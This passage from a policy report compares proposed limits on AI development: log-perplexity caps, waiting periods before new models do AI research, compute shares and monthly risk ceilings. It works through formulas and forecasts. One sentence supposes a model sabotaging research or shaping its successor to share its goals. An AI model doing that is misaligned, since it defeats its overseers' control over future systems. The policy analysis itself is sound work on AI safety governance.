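Another objection is that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that developers could not fully use under the limit. The AI Futures Project calls this unused progress an "overhang". If someone stole the discoveries, or the limit ended, capability could rise very quickly to about where it would have been without the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, objects for this reason to limiting trained models instead of the research behind them. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge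 that almost every way of slowing AI has a similar problem. For example, a company that moves chips away from research can later move them back.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a log-perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think even a temporary delay is useful unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time does good, and that developers could improve the standard as they found loopholes. But they prefer other measures, and would support this one more strongly if it also limited progress in pre-training algorithms. Their argument for acting at once depends on their belief that AI is already moving too fast. Nobody knows which score is dangerous, and that matters more to a regulator that doubts this belief.

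Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed an evolving limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* does not specify a number for the limit or who would enforce it. Log-perplexity alone could not show whether a model was within such a limit, because it measures how well the model predicts text, not how its abilities compare with people's.

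### Making new models wait before they do AI research

A government could instead slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* calls this the biggest question in the debate over slowing AI. Pachocki warns that AI could produce a rush of advances in pre-training as early as 2027, and says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

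Amodei proposes a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The company could sell the model to customers during the wait.

The wait does not stop research, because the company still has its previous model. If the new model would make research r times as fast and the wait lasts w days, each generation loses about:

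delay = w × (1 − 1/r)

A 60-day wait sets research back by 30 days if the model would double the speed of research, but by only about 5 days if it would raise it by 10%. This simplified formula ignores later generations of models, but it shows why the rule has the most effect when AI is improving itself quickly. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly have less reason to oppose the rule, since it would do very little if they are right.

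Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures are medians from wide ranges. The first row also assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, but a developer could release many small upgrades and claim that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland estimates that postponing a pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

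Anthropic has said it will try the 14-day wait as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer inadequate and supposes that AI might need six more generations to become extremely capable. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models.

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then have new models before AI researchers did, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. To enforce either rule, auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether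 it was AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety work would make that decision harder.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is less sure that governments should slow AI at all. Its paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds evidence that AI research is moving quickly towards full automation, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or what risks it will bring. A slowdown could also delay medical cures and economic growth. IFP therefore wants governments to act only once automated research passes a set threshold. It supports preparing now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly designed rules such as broad bans on data centres.

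### Reserving compute for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project proposes that at least 70% of compute go to customers and at least 25% to safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. Unlike a cap on training, this rule would also limit the experiments behind new algorithms and the compute that AI systems use while doing research.

The slowdown from cutting capability research's share of compute depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan assumes that a company now uses half its compute for capability research and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Under these assumptions, cutting the share to 5% would reduce research speed to √0.1, or about 32%, of its earlier level. If the published safety work helped capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, speed would fall only to 45%.

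The effect also wears off as the company buys more chips. If its total compute doubles every six months, 5% of the total equals the original research compute after about 20 months. With the help from safety research, this takes 14 months. These calculations leave out any acceleration from AI doing the research.

The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the delay would come while AI was still relatively weak, although slowing down matters more later. It therefore proposes that the government measure companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares. Early delay still has some value if a company cannot protect its models, because it leaves rivals less to steal or copy.

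A government that needed to act quickly could temporarily require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research, and no company could train a frontier model. But companies might generate training data in advance, and their engineers would still find ways to run models more efficiently.

### Capping the estimated risk each month

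These rules restrain AI development regardless of how careful a company is. The AI Futures Project also suggested limiting risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the limit might be 1% a month. A company with strong evidence of safety could then develop AI faster, and companies would have a reason to choose safer designs even if they were less efficient.

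The 1% comes from a judgement that good regulation could reduce the total risk from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51 (1 − e^(−0.51) = 0.40). Dividing that among three companies over 18 months gives about 0.0095 per company per month, or roughly 1%. The AI Futures Project itself calls 1% enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

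A monthly ceiling does not limit the total risk. If three companies each stayed at 1% a month for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.54), or 42%. After 30 months it would be 59%. A regulator that expects a long slowdown would also need to limit the risk accumulated over the whole period.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests whether a government could promise both a risk ceiling and a limited delay. In the model, the monthly hazard is:

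hazard = (danger of operating the model + danger of advancing to the next one) × e^(−S)

S is accumulated safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. The takeoff again lasts 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more months. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, slightly above the 1% in the original proposal.

Without safety knowledge, the hazard of operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so they need at least 17 months to meet the ceiling. The 30 months available are enough only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. A ceiling of 1% per company would require 19 months and research at least 64% as productive as he assumes.

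That minimum leaves no compute for developing AI, so Gan also looks for a workable plan. Companies would spend the first year entirely on safety, then follow the full-speed path a year late. Because their compute would have quadrupled by then, capability research would need only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest could go to safety. Companies can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At that value, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get no new service for 30 months and lose 13% of its value over five years.

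Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so a government could not know whether it could keep such a promise. The starting risk matters just as much. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, not 75%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the danger of every model were proportionally lower, the 19 months needed under a 1% ceiling would fall to about eight. A ceiling can therefore be almost impossible or fairly easy to meet, depending on estimates that experts disagree about widely.

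Companies could also influence those estimates. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he does not know how to specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He claims that Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy. A government could also misuse discretion in estimating risk to punish a company it disliked. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal rule, if governments could carry it out well. By December, Lifland was recommending caps on research compute and citing an AI Futures Project post that argued against basing a slowdown on safety assessments for now.

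### Comparing the limits

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, since no regulator has compared these limits in practice.

| Limit | Known before training? | Comparable across developers? | Hard to manipulate? | Close to the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, with shared counting rules | Fairly, for runs inspectors know about | No |
| Log-perplexity | Only as a forecast | Only with shared test data and a score per byte | Only with expert auditors | Closer, but misses post-training |
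| Waiting period | The length is known, but not always which models must wait | Yes, if "more capable" has a common test | Only if auditors can recognise AI research | Close to runaway self-improvement, not to misuse |
| Minimum compute shares | Yes | Yes, though 5% is more for a larger company | Only if auditors can check how companies label their work | No |
| Estimated risk | Only as a forecast | Only with the same assessors and methods | No | Yes |

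The measures most closely tied to harm are generally the hardest to know in advance and to check. This is a good reason to combine a simple limit with one more closely tied to danger.

**Training compute and log-perplexity.** Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and models with a log-perplexity below 0.75. A developer with much better algorithms can't use them to get around the compute limit, because it would reach the log-perplexity limit first. If a developer makes its model score badly to avoid the log-perplexity limit, it still has to stop at 10²⁵ FLOP, and it can calculate the run's compute before it starts. Together the two limits cover pre-training well, but a developer could still improve a lawful model considerably with a small amount of post-training.

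**Log-perplexity and a waiting period.** The waiting period can depend on tests of the finished model, so it also covers abilities that come from post-training. If post-training produced a superhuman AI researcher, the company could not immediately use it to design a successor. The log-perplexity limit would still apply after the wait ended. Together, the two rules would not prevent people from misusing the new model, because companies could release it during the wait.

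**Minimum compute shares and a risk ceiling.** The shares slow AI from the start, using records that auditors can check, but they don't change as danger rises. A ceiling mainly restricts the company later. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard passes the ceiling only in the fourteenth month, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. With both rules, the shares would still restrain the company if assessors were too lenient, and assessors could stop research that became dangerous despite the shares.

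Compute shares and a waiting period also work at different times, with the shares slowing weaker AI more and the wait slowing stronger AI more. The AI Futures Project still recommends choosing one or the other, but would allow a minimum safety share alongside a wait. Training caps and compute shares overlap most. Both are measured in computation, so a better algorithm would weaken both.
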